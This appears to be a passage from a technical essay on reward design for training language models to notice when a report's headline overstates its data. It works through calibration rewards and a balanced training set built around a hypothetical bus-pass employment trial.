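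A short calculation shows how the imbalance can arise. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability *p* that a text contains an error. If it marks one, it expects to earn *ps*, where *s* is its average score for marking a real error. If it marks nothing, it expects to earn *k*(1 − *p*), where *k* is the reward for correct silence. Marking an error pays only if

*p* > *k* / (*k* + *s*).

With *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.4, the model should stay silent unless it is more than 71% sure. Lowering *k* to 0.4 lowers that threshold to 50%. As the model gets better at marking errors, *s* rises, so a developer has to raise *k* during training to keep the same threshold.

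*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) avoids this problem by rewarding only the yes-or-no verdict. One small model writes unsupported statements and another learns to detect them. The first model can't reliably mark which of its own words are unsupported, so the method has no correct quotations to grade against. This makes training data easy to produce, but the method doesn't check the model's reasons.

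### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state how confident it is and leave the threshold for later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a reward that adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. If *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)².

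A correct answer stated with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If an answer is correct with probability *p*, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*, which yields *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct just because it can better predict whether that answer is right.

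A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under it, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It could do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

In a test with questions about short passages, ordinary reinforcement learning left a gap of 0.37 between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On other kinds of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with ordinary training. Confidence that is reliable on the training task may therefore be much less reliable on unfamiliar sources.

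The share of mismatches in the training data also affects the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose half of the training sources contain a mismatch, and the model assigns a new source an 80% chance of containing one, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one source in ten is mismatched in ordinary reading, the odds should be nine times lower, or 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. A developer can make this adjustment after training, but only with a good estimate of the real rate.

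In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. A model trained this way could list the possible faults in a source and how likely each one is. On medical cases, lists of three diagnoses contained more correct ones after this training than after training for single answers, but the first diagnosis was right less often (43% of cases, compared with 55%). On programming problems, the first answer improved. A two-sentence summary has room for one warning at most, so the quality of the first answer matters more than the length of the list.

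### A training set built from one report

These methods can be combined. One example could be a report on a trial in which 2,000 jobseekers either did or did not receive a free bus pass. After six months, 41% of those with a pass had found work, compared with 38% of the others, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 7.3). The headline is "Free bus passes get jobseekers into work", which the result doesn't establish.

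The developer first changes the headline and keeps the data. One new headline says that passes "may help" jobseekers into work, and another says they "make little difference". The second also doesn't match the data, because the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Next, the developer changes the data and keeps each headline. In one version, 47% of those with a pass find work. In another, the trial has 20,000 participants and finds almost no difference. The table shows all nine combinations, with the confidence interval for each result.

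| Headline | 47% and 38% (4.7 to 13.3) | 41% and 38% (−1.3 to 7.3) | 38.2% and 38.0% (−1.1 to 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes get jobseekers into work | Sound, 3 copies | Overstated, 1 copy | Contradicted, 2 copies |
| Passes may help | Understated, 2 copies | Sound, 2 copies | Disputed |
| Passes make little difference | Contradicted, 1 copy | Overstated, 1 copy | Sound, 2 copies |

Competent readers could disagree about whether an interval that reaches 1.5 points justifies "may help", so the developer leaves that version out. The developer sets the number of copies of each remaining version so that each headline is justified in exactly half of its appearances, and each result appears with a justified headline exactly half the time. A model that looks only at the wording, or only at the data, can therefore do no better than chance. The copies should differ in places, names and phrasing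 so that the model can't memorize them. Someone also has to check that every table and sentence in a copy agrees with the new numbers, or the model may learn to spot careless editing.

To balance political direction, the developer writes a matching report, with the same results and equivalent headlines, on a measure that is more popular on the right, such as cutting benefits for people who miss appointments. Each copy then appears under two plausible publishers, for example a university and a think tank that favors the policy. This turns the 14 copies into 56, and a model can't use the policy or the publisher to guess which ones are sound.

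Most of the requests should ask for a two-sentence summary and not mention errors, because the model should learn to notice them unprompted. For the original report, a good answer would be: "The report concludes that free bus passes get jobseekers into work. But the difference it found, 41% compared with 38%, is too uncertain to show that they do." For the version with 47%, the summary should give only the result. If the headline says "may help" but the result is 47%, the summary should mention that the evidence is stronger than the headline suggests. A few requests should ask only what the authors claim, so that the model learns to answer that question without adding a warning.

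When the model gives a warning during reinforcement learning, it also submits the conclusion and the result behind the warning. The user doesn't see this submission. A program checks that both passages are in the report and match the answer key. A correct warning with both passages earns the full reward, and so does a plain summary of a sound version, adjusted by *k* if necessary. A generic caveat about a sound version counts as a false alarm. A summary that attributes the model's own conclusion to the authors earns nothing, even if the conclusion is right.

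The developer knows in advance whether a summary needs a warning, so the grading model only has to check whether it contains one. This limits the damage from AI graders that reward qualifications whether or not they are needed.

Researchers have tested some of these steps in training, though mostly on simpler tasks.

| Step | Status | Nearest training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change the framing, keep the data | Tested on single claims | Aarnes and Setty |
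| Change the data, keep the framing | Tested on single claims | Schuster and colleagues |
| Include sound sources | Tested on news previews | Li and colleagues |
| Include understated versions | Proposal | Apparently none |
| Balance political direction | Proposal | Apparently none |
| Require the right passages | Tested in fact-checking | He and colleagues |
| Reward silence on sound sources | Tested on unsupported statements | *SOPO* |
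| Ask for a summary, not a verdict | Proposal | Apparently none |

The last step is the most uncertain, because in the training experiments on claims, previews and papers, the model was always told what to judge. A model could learn to find mismatches on request and still leave them out of its summaries. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on direct questions and another on summaries, using the same 56 reports and many others like them. Both copies would then summarize real reports labeled by experts, including some with kinds of mismatch that were missing from the training data. If the copy trained on summaries caught more mismatches and raised no more false alarms, the extra work of writing and grading summaries would be worthwhile.
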